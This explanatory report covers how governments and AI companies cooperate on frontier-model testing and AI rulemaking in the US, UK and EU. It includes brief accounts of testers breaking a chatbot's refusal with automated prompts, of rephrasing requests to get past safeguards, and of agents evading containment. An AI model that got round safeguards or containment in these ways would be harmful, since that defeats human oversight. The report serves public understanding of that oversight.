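# How governments work with AI companies on policy and on testing AI models

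## Why do governments need AI companies to make policy and test models?

Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union involve artificial intelligence companies when they write rules for AI. Government scientists also test the companies' most capable models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before the public can use them. In Britain and the United States, this testing depends mostly on the companies' consent. Governments and companies work together because the companies own the models and employ most of the people who understand them, while governments can make laws and have information about weapons and enemies that they will not share with private firms.

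### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question and translate a letter, whereas a chess program only plays chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by a large international group of researchers, uses roughly this definition. One example is Mythos, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Anthropic kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

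A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In spring 2026, for instance, British government testers had models from Anthropic and OpenAI carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The models could finish it much faster than the 20 hours it would usually take a skilled human hacker.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the public or customers can use the model. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and some of the models had still not come out, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that houses CAISI.)

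Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. They can make a chatbot refuse to list the ingredients of a nerve agent, but the model may still contain that knowledge. Testers therefore have to find out both what a model could do and how hard it is to make it do that. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps.

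The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can download and run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases models this way. A developer cannot recall a model once others have copies, and anyone with a copy can modify it to weaken its safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model this year may be present next year in a model that anyone can download.

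### Four ways to make the rules

Under state regulation, the government writes the rules and enforces them. For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts this with the treatment of AI. The comparison is fair, but a regulator can crash a car without the maker's help. It can't run an unreleased AI model until the developer allows it, because the model is stored on the developer's computers.

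Under self-regulation, by contrast, companies voluntarily adopt guidelines and oversight "without direct legal mandates", as *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) puts it. Examples include the promises that leading companies made to the White House in July 2023 and the safety frameworks that several developers have published. Anthropic's framework commits the company to tighter security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological or nuclear weapons. Reputation, contracts and pressure between firms enforce these commitments. Self-regulation can move faster than major laws, which take years to pass while the best models improve from month to month, but nobody independent vouches for the result. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates measures for governing AI models in use under four political scenarios. It ranks pure self-regulation as the weakest of the four, partly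 because some of the measures mean nothing without a trusted third party to verify them.

In co-regulation, companies help to write rules that the state enforces. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out how they can comply. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that fines come only from the Act, not the Code, so a company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. How large a role the state plays here is debatable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) classifies the Code and the Act's technical standards as self-regulation, because industry shapes both and providers keep considerable discretion over what their obligations mean in practice.

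In a multi-stakeholder process, companies, researchers, campaign groups and officials all take part in writing rules. The term doesn't specify who enforces the rules, so it can overlap with the other arrangements. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code in such a process, and the Code is backed by law. NIST (2023) used a similar process when it invited participants into a consortium to develop ways of evaluating AI systems, but no comparable law backed that work.

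### What each side holds

AI companies have the models and the computing power to build them. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public. A state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing and talent, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so almost no one else can afford to build one independently. In 2023 the UK government announced priority access to the country's new public supercomputers for its testing institute. This access helps officials study frontier models but does not give them one of their own.

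Governments also need engineers, whom AI companies can pay far more. The New York Times reported that staff at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, excluding senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. A government that recruits this way relies on people's sense of duty, which may not attract enough engineers.

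Finally, the companies have internal records of what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model scored on their own tests. Much of this stays private, partly for good reasons such as security and intellectual property. UK AISI's researchers get no information about how developers train the leading models.

This missing record leads to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Officials who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for proof, the harm may happen first. Rules can also easily miss their target. For example, some current rules use the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide which duties apply to it. Developers have since found that they can make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. The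 engineers who build the models are likely to spot a problem like that long before a legislator does.

Governments, for their part, have legal powers and secret knowledge. The EU can fine companies, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and its sister model Fable in 2026. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work takes "very sensitive knowledge". In the United States, a taskforce led by CAISI pools such knowledge from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. It had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

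Companies also need governments' power to bring them together, though this need is less obvious. Competition law and worries about trade secrets limit what rival firms can tell each other, and the British founding paper proposed the institute as a trusted go-between.

Finally, governments can claim to speak for the public. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute while he was prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Even a well-meaning company has an economic reason to test less than the public would want. Many of the possible harms from AI fall on people other than the company and its customers, and a firm that delays a release for more tests may lose business to a less careful rival.

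### One test that neither side can do well alone

Suppose that a developer has a new model and somebody wants to know whether it would help an amateur to make a biological weapon.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual methods for testing models. Testers can give the model large sets of questions and have software grade the answers against marking schemes that specialists wrote. Specialists can also probe the model themselves for anything dangerous. The most expensive method is a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others use existing tools such as internet search. The difference between the groups' results is the "uplift".

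Nobody can directly test whether an AI model would help someone make a weapon, because that would mean making one. Testers instead use a proxy, a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. A company is badly placed to judge alone whether it is the right proxy. It can hire excellent biologists and write a very hard exam, but information about who would-be attackers are and which steps they fail at is often highly sensitive. Without it, the company may not know whether a high score indicates real danger.

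A government working alone may know exactly what to test for but have no model to test, because only the developer has copies before release. If officials wait until release, they have to break the model's safeguards before they can measure what it can do without them. The New York Times watched four UK AISI experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, a bacterial weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. This shows that safeguards can fail, but it is a slow way to learn everything the model can do. A developer can speed up the work by providing a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, as developers frequently do for CAISI. Governments also need developers to fix the flaws that testing finds. The British team passes its findings to the companies,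 which then try to fix the problem.

With an open-weight model, officials need no permission. They can download it like anyone else, but so can the amateur.

Results from these tests are worth having. UK AISI found that AI models make a non-expert almost five times likelier to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch than the internet alone does, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A workable protocol is still some way short of a weapon, which is the usual limit of a proxy. The method itself is not settled either. In late November 2026 CAISI was asking for public comment on a draft about how to measure uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

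Anthropic and the US government split the work of testing AI models for nuclear weapons risks. Anthropic writes that the secrecy around nuclear weapons makes such testing "challenging for a private company acting alone". Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, spent a year probing Anthropic's models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs that could be shared outside classified settings. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. Because the government could not share its secrets and the company could not share its users' conversations, they tested the filter on hundreds of invented conversations. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. On real traffic it did raise some, for example by flagging conversations that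 were only about news from the Middle East. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly sorted these as harmless. All of these figures are Anthropic's own.

### The main actors

- CAISI tests models for the US government and is the industry's main point of contact there. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, took the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and changed its name again in autumn 2026. It has about $10 million a year.
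- The US National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, contributes expertise to the testing taskforce that CAISI leads.
- UK AISI has roughly 100 staff and £360 million of government money behind it. It has no regulatory power.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, started the work on the Code of Practice, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recounts.
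- The frontier developers are the few firms that build frontier models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and by May 2026 all five had agreed to give CAISI early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
- Outside evaluators are private or nonprofit bodies that test models or audit a developer's controls. The security firm Irregular, which has tested a model for Meta, is one.
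- Campaign groups, such as the AI Now Institute and the civil rights nonprofit Upturn, press for the interests of people who neither build the models nor regulate them.

### How it began in 2023

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023, and recalled them saying that the pace of AI had surprised even them. That November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, on 1 November, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced that the United States would set up an AI safety institute, which the Commerce Department placed under NIST. "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," she said, according to Rappler. The next day Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute, which took over the research of an existing government taskforce. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that day,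 records that ten countries, the EU and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, before and after deployment. Under its founding paper, the British institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or have responsibility for release decisions. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of only three civil society representatives at the table, praised the testing commitments, but warned in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

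### The public's position

Most people cannot judge for themselves whether a new model is dangerous, so they rely on the officials who test it and write the rules. Those officials rely on the developers, who make money by releasing models, for access before release, information about how the model was built, and much of the expertise needed to write workable rules.

UK AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, yet it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But the companies can withdraw that goodwill. Britain had not made pre-deployment testing compulsory by August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, and Transformer found in its account of CAISI that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government had any legal duty to listen to the centre. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position,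 because a developer can limit their access or stop using them. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors that the companies choose. "Entirely" goes too far while UK AISI publishes its own findings, but it is closer to the truth in the United States, where the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026.

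## When must a government consult companies and others before it sets AI rules?

Governments have to consult less often than one might expect. American agencies must invite public comment before they issue most binding regulations. When they need a technical standard, they must look first to those written by private bodies, and when they form a committee of outside advisers, they must do so openly. A president can still sign an executive order without consulting anyone, and few of these requirements apply to voluntary schemes, the form that most federal policy on frontier models has taken. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consult interested parties on technical standards, but lets it choose whom to invite when it has a code of practice written.

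All of these duties concern whom officials must consult. After consulting them, officials may still decide as they see fit, provided they can give reasons.

### Standards written by private bodies

A technical standard is an agreed specification or method, such as a fixed procedure for measuring how well a model can hack. Under the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, U.S. federal agencies "shall use" standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies", private organisations where interested parties agree on standards together. Agencies also "shall consult" those bodies, but they have to help draft standards only when that serves the public interest and fits their mission and budget. If a private standard would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", the head of the agency may use another one but must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's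 budget office.

*OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the budget office's instructions for applying the law, sets five tests for a standards body. Openness means interested parties can take part on equal terms and see how the work proceeds. Balance means a broad range of parties has a meaningful role and no single interest dominates. Due process requires published procedures, notice of meetings, and enough time to study drafts and object to them. The body must also offer an impartial appeal to people who think it broke its own procedures, and must reach consensus, defined as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

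A campaign group could have the right to join such a body but be unable to afford it, since drafting a standard can take years of meetings. The Circular states that fees and ways of taking part can keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public, but it lists this only as a factor that agencies "should consider".

The "must" in the Circular is also weaker than it looks, because agencies decide for themselves whether a standard is "impractical", a term that covers any standard that would be inadequate, inefficient or less useful than another. The Circular gives no one new grounds to sue.

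For frontier models the exceptions may matter more than the rule, because much of the science of testing them is too new to have consensus standards. Where none exists, an agency may write its own standard, ask a standards organisation to develop one, or consider other standards that companies already use widely. This last option could favour the largest developers. In September 2026 six of them signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, and promised to "meet regularly to establish standards". The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that these meetings might raise antitrust concerns. A group of six signatories would plainly fail the balance test, but an agency that found no consensus standard could still adopt the group's standards.

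### Binding regulations and executive orders

The broadest duty to consult in American law comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency that wants to issue a binding regulation must publish a proposal, let anyone send written comments, consider them, and explain the basis of the final rule. This process is called notice-and-comment rulemaking. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency doesn't answer the significant comments. Companies and individuals have the same right to comment, although a company like OpenAI can pay for a better-researched submission.

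The Act has large exceptions. Agencies may skip the procedure for military and foreign affairs, for contracts and grants, for non-binding guidance, and when they find "good cause". Congress has separately exempted export controls, so the Commerce Department did not have to consult the public before it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026. That was probably the harshest federal action against a frontier developer that year.

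A US president can issue an executive order without a proposal or comment period, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An executive order instructs officials, and it generally can't impose new duties on private companies unless a statute allows it. If an agency carries out the order by writing a binding regulation, it must take comments, but it doesn't have to if it sets up a voluntary program.

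On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers" for early government access to the models most capable of hacking. Officials therefore had to work with developers, but the order names no other outside group for that task. It also rules out compulsory licensing, so there was no regulation to put out for comment, and it creates no right that a court could enforce. People outside the industry had to request documents instead. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies for the framework's unpublished terms, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

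An executive order can name a wider range of groups to consult. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told agencies to take into account the views of industry, academia, civil society and labour unions, among others, but only "as feasible". Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Governments can also ask for views when no law requires it. The Trump White House received more than 10,000 public comments on its 2025 AI Action Plan, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). Because the plan was not a regulation, the White House did not have to reply to them.

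### Committees of outside advisers

Officials may prefer advice from a small group of experts to written comments from the public. Congress regulated such groups in 1972 with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2009), many citizens and legislators had come to think that the government's advisory committees were wasteful and poorly controlled, and some thought that committees meeting behind closed doors failed to represent the public.

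The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not require the president or agencies to seek advice. It applies when either sets up or uses a group to get advice and at least one member is not a federal official. The current text, the U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), requires such a committee to file a charter before it meets, announce its meetings, open them to the public, keep detailed minutes and make its papers available. Members of the public may attend and, within reasonable rules, speak or file statements. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the committee must have safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by whoever appointed it. If a presidential committee submits a public report, the president must tell Congress within a year what he will do about it or why he will do nothing.

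Officials may close part of a meeting if they give written reasons, and the permitted grounds include classified information and trade secrets. A committee on testing frontier models would regularly deal with both. The Act also exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials and those set up or used by the CIA or the Federal Reserve. A committee of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is exempt if the director decides that national security prevents it from complying.

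Two lawsuits from 2026 give some idea of what happens when officials ignore the Act. The first concerned the president's Religious Liberty Commission. An interfaith coalition sued in February over missing records, and the government then published transcripts, minutes and testimony. Christianity Daily's *Federal Judge Ends Challenge to Trump Religious Liberty Commission After Document Release* (2026) reports that a court then dismissed the case, and that the coalition's lawyers said the commission had also agreed to take public comments on a draft report. The commission submitted its report around the end of its term in July. Openness this late can still inform the public, but it is less likely to change the advice.

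The second case is closer to AI. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons, and named Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who runs the arms maker Anduril, among its co-directors. Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued. Their complaint, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), alleges that the panel had already met at least twice in breach of the Act. It also alleges that the panel has no charter, gives no public notice of its meetings and is not fairly balanced, and that more than a dozen other members also stand to gain from its recommendations. The groups want the court to stop the panel's work, order the release of its records and bar the Pentagon from relying on its advice, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until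 Legal Compliance* (2026).

On 23 November the judge called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records (IBTimes UK, *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*, 2026). She had not yet decided whether the panel broke the law. The panel's findings are due on 28 January 2027, so the Pentagon may receive them before the court rules.

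### A task group comments on the incident guidance

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent, during training or testing, does something nobody told it to do and gets around the controls meant to contain it. CAISI led NIST's part of the work. The practices cover preparing for such incidents, detecting them, shutting the agent down, confirming that it is contained before work resumes, and notifying the government.

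The trade news site ExecutiveGov reports that members of Task Group 8, which works on what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them, "provided feedback". The group is part of a consortium that NIST began assembling in 2023. When the Commerce Department launched the consortium in February 2024, it named more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as universities, nonprofits and smaller firms. ExecutiveGov doesn't report who commented, what they said or whether NIST changed anything in response. The big developers probably sit in Task Group 8, in which case they were commenting on advice addressed to them.

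None of this breaks the rules on notice and comment, because the practices are not binding. It is less clear whether the Advisory Committee Act applies to the consortium. NIST built it as a research partnership, and members join by signing a research agreement. But commenting on a draft for the government looks a lot like giving advice, so a challenger could argue that the Act's requirements should apply.

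NIST took a more open approach a few weeks later, when CAISI put its draft on measuring uplift out for public comment. The law required neither public comment nor the task group that NIST used for the incident guidance. As a result, critics outside the consortium could formally object to the uplift draft but may not have seen the incident guidance until it was finished.

### The Super Intelligence Force

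The widest consultation on AI that the Trump administration has promised may have the weakest legal basis. On 4 October 2026 the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in a social media post. It is to lead engagement with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and industry, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon (a defendant in the Project Meridian suit) and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel.

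The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report, according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its report is therefore due in mid-February 2027. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, among other things. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI labs to report breaches and hacking to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

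No statute requires the Force to hear from any of the groups on the president's list. If it never meets with churches or consumer organisations, they can object politically but will probably have no legal claim.

AI companies are unlikely to be left out. Gold reports that the Force plans to engage with frontier developers throughout its work. Michael will build a system for labs to report breaches and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A separate working group led by Clayton and the National Cyber Director will deal with the Accord that the companies signed. Officials need to talk to the labs to do either job, but they could do both without consulting anyone else.

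Whether the Force must at least meet in public depends on who its members are. If they are all federal officials, the Advisory Committee Act does not apply. Hindustan Times reports that the charter lists two outsiders, the former AI czar David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, as "external participants". That label may be enough to exempt the Force from the Act. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the federal appeals court in Washington held that outsiders who take part in meetings don't count as members unless they have a vote or a veto.

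If a court decided that Sacks and Rice were members, Clayton could also try to use the national security exemption for his office. Because the president created the Force, Clayton might have to argue that his office "utilized" it. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3309, an intelligence director who creates an exempt committee must give Congress's intelligence committees a list of its members and the reasons for the exemption. Clayton did not create the Force, so it is unclear whether even that duty would apply.

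One part of the project does seem to fall under the Act. At its first meeting the Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, whose members come mostly from outside government. The council will examine cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Its meetings on these subjects should be open unless officials give written reasons to close them, and critics could question whether its membership is balanced.

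Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relays from Bloomberg. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by authority from Congress. Her point is also fair when applied to consultation, because a president who starts it by announcement can end it the same way.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

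The European Commission has a firmer duty to consult than the White House does. The EU treaties require it to consult widely before it proposes legislation, and it did so before proposing the AI Act. Three articles of the Act, which was adopted in 2024, determine who can give input on the details, and they vary considerably in how strongly they require consultation.

Under Article 56, the AI Office "may invite" all providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities, to take part in drawing up a code of practice. Civil society, industry, academia, independent experts and the firms that build on others' models "may support the process". No one, including the companies, has a right to take part, but the wording favors providers, who can be invited to participate, while a consumer group can only lend support. The closest the article comes to an obligation is that the AI Office, together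 with a board of member states' representatives, "shall aim to ensure" that a code takes due account of everyone's interests, including those of affected people. A breach would be hard to prove in court because the Office only has to aim for that result. The Office did open the drafting of the 2025 Code to all of these groups.

Article 40 requires the Commission to consult the board and relevant stakeholders, including the advisory forum described below, when it prepares a request for a technical standard. European standards organisations, which are private associations, then write the standard. A company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Those who take part in writing standards must also seek to promote balanced representation and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders, though the Act does not oblige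 them to achieve either. As in the American system, campaign groups can take part, but the Act does not provide money for their experts to attend.

Article 67 requires the Commission to set up an advisory forum and appoint a balanced membership from industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia, with commercial and non-commercial interests also in balance. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. It may write opinions when the Commission or the board asks for them. The article does not require open meetings, so an American advisory committee that follows the law governing it is more visible to the public. The European forum has the advantage that the Commission can't decide not to have one.

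If the Commission skipped a required consultation, the EU's courts could annul the resulting measure. Private challengers usually have to show that the measure concerns them directly and individually, which is very difficult for a campaign group. Challengers can also complain to the European Ombudsman, whose findings do not bind the Commission.

### The duties side by side

| Instrument | Who must be heard | Are meetings public? | What follows if officials ignore it |
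|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 standards law and Circular A-119 | Private consensus standards bodies | The bodies' procedures must be open to interested parties | The agency owes the budget office an explanation; the Circular adds no grounds to sue |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Anyone who sends a written comment on a proposed regulation | No meeting required; the proposal is public | A court can strike down the regulation |
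| Executive Order 14409 | AI developers | No requirement | The order gives nobody a right to sue |
| Federal Advisory Committee Act | No one in particular, but membership must be balanced and the public may file statements | Yes, unless officials close them with written reasons | A court can order the release of records; challengers also ask courts to halt a committee's work |
| AI Act, Article 56 (codes of practice) | No one by right; the AI Office may invite providers, and others may support | No requirement | Probably nothing |
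| AI Act, Article 40 (standards) | The member states' board and relevant stakeholders, including the advisory forum | No requirement | Annulment is possible, but few private parties can bring a case |
| AI Act, Article 67 (advisory forum) | No duty to ask its opinion under this article, but members must be balanced | No requirement; the annual report is public | As for Article 40 |
| NIST consortium | No one; members comment when NIST asks | No requirement, unless the Advisory Committee Act applies | Nothing, unless the Advisory Committee Act applies |
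| Super Intelligence Force | No one by law; the president listed companies, consumers, religious groups and others | Only if the Advisory Committee Act applies | Political criticism, and a lawsuit if the Advisory Committee Act applies |

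## How much influence did companies have on the EU's Code of Practice?

Companies probably influenced the Code more than any other outside group. The independent experts who wrote it held separate workshops for companies, and in the third draft they made several changes that Google and Microsoft had wanted. But they kept a requirement, which companies had resisted, for outsiders to test the riskiest models. It is hard to tell whether the companies got their changes because they had good arguments or because the European Commission needed their signatures. The Code is the best-documented case of companies and others writing AI rules together, because the experts published three drafts and campaigners saw some of the companies' confidential lobbying papers.

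### From the first call to the final text

On 30 July 2024 the European Commission (2024) invited model providers (the companies that put general-purpose models on the market), firms that build on those models, campaign groups, copyright holders, academics and independent experts to help draw up the Code. They had until 25 August to apply. A written consultation that opened at the same time drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September.

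The AI Office appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical ways to reduce risks, and governance inside companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired another. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs partly for their independence, including the absence of financial interests.

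Providers could attend the working groups like everyone else, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) gives the reason that the Code was mainly addressed to them. Participants could repeat what they heard in these workshops but not reveal who had said it. The AI Office promised to share minutes with everyone in the wider process.

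The chairs based their first draft, published on 14 November, on the written consultation and the first provider workshop, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The companies had therefore discussed the content with the chairs before the working groups had a draft.

Everyone had two weeks to comment on the first draft, four weeks over Christmas for the second, published on 19 December 2024, and less than three weeks for the third, published on 11 March 2025. The chairs were also short of time. They published the second draft three weeks after comments closed on the first, which had drawn 354 responses. They warned readers that if a passage had not changed, they might not have got to it yet.

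After March 2025 the chairs wrote the final version without publishing another draft. They missed the 2 May deadline, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few that make the most advanced models.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign any of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). TechInformed reported that xAI criticized the rest for "overreach".

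The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, down from 28 in an earlier copy, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Eight small organisations, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, are no longer listed, and one company, AI Studio Delta, has joined. No major developer has left the list, which still includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. Meta is still missing, as are DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers, so several makers of leading open-weight models have not accepted the Code.

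The Commission promises companies that sign the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the Code consistently, so they can influence how officials interpret it.

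### The duty to bring in outside evaluators

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, but not to hire outsiders to do it. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, mentions "internal or independent external testing". The chairs went further in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), proposing that signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, for example by the AI Office or suitable private evaluators. They thought this would give a more accurate view of the risks and provide assurance to people outside the company.

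They also published their doubts alongside the proposal, asking when outside testing might be unnecessary or even counterproductive, who would count as a suitable evaluator, and how the Code could allow for an evaluation industry that was still immature.

Companies pushed back against outside assessments, according to an employee of a nonprofit that works on AI governance, who added that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, quotes the employee. The think tank interface, by contrast, argued for robust outside assessments and wanted the AI Office and member states to fund the growth of a market in assessors, so that there would be enough of them.

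The duty to get an outside assessment remained through all the drafts, with exceptions. The commitments in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) let a developer skip the assessment if its model counted as sufficiently safe. Under Appendix 3.5 of the final safety chapter, a company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

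The second exception is easy to explain without lobbying. The chairs had raised the shortage of evaluators in November 2024, and interface, which wanted a strong duty, saw the same problem. The first exception may matter more in practice, because a company that releases a slightly better model every few months could use it often. Companies may have narrowed the duty, but it survived, and with two stated exceptions it is easier to enforce than the first draft's "sufficient" testing, which could have meant almost anything.

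### The list of risks

The companies did better on the list of risks they must assess. In the first draft, the chairs listed six risks that signatories would have had to treat as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination.

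In the second draft, the chairs added a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Google and Microsoft then sent papers to EU member states that used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be moved into that category. The chairs moved it in the third draft, after which a company had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in "great concern". Some of them had helped to shape the Act, according to Fortune (2025).

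The final Code names four risks that every signatory with a highly capable model must assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not among them. Automated AI research is also no longer listed separately, although Corporate Europe Observatory does not attribute that change to lobbying. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, through structured methods such as scenario analysis and expert consultation. Whether discrimination counts as one of these risks depends largely on the company's own analysis.

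The chairs asked in their first draft what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic, so they had not settled the list of systemic risks before the lobbying began. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the new draft as more streamlined and said that the chairs wanted to balance clear commitments with flexibility, but it did not mention the change on discrimination.

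There was a reasonable legal argument for that change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and even a fairly weak model can discriminate, for example when it sorts job applications. But the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination. The chairs could have defended either result, so lobbying may well have decided the matter.

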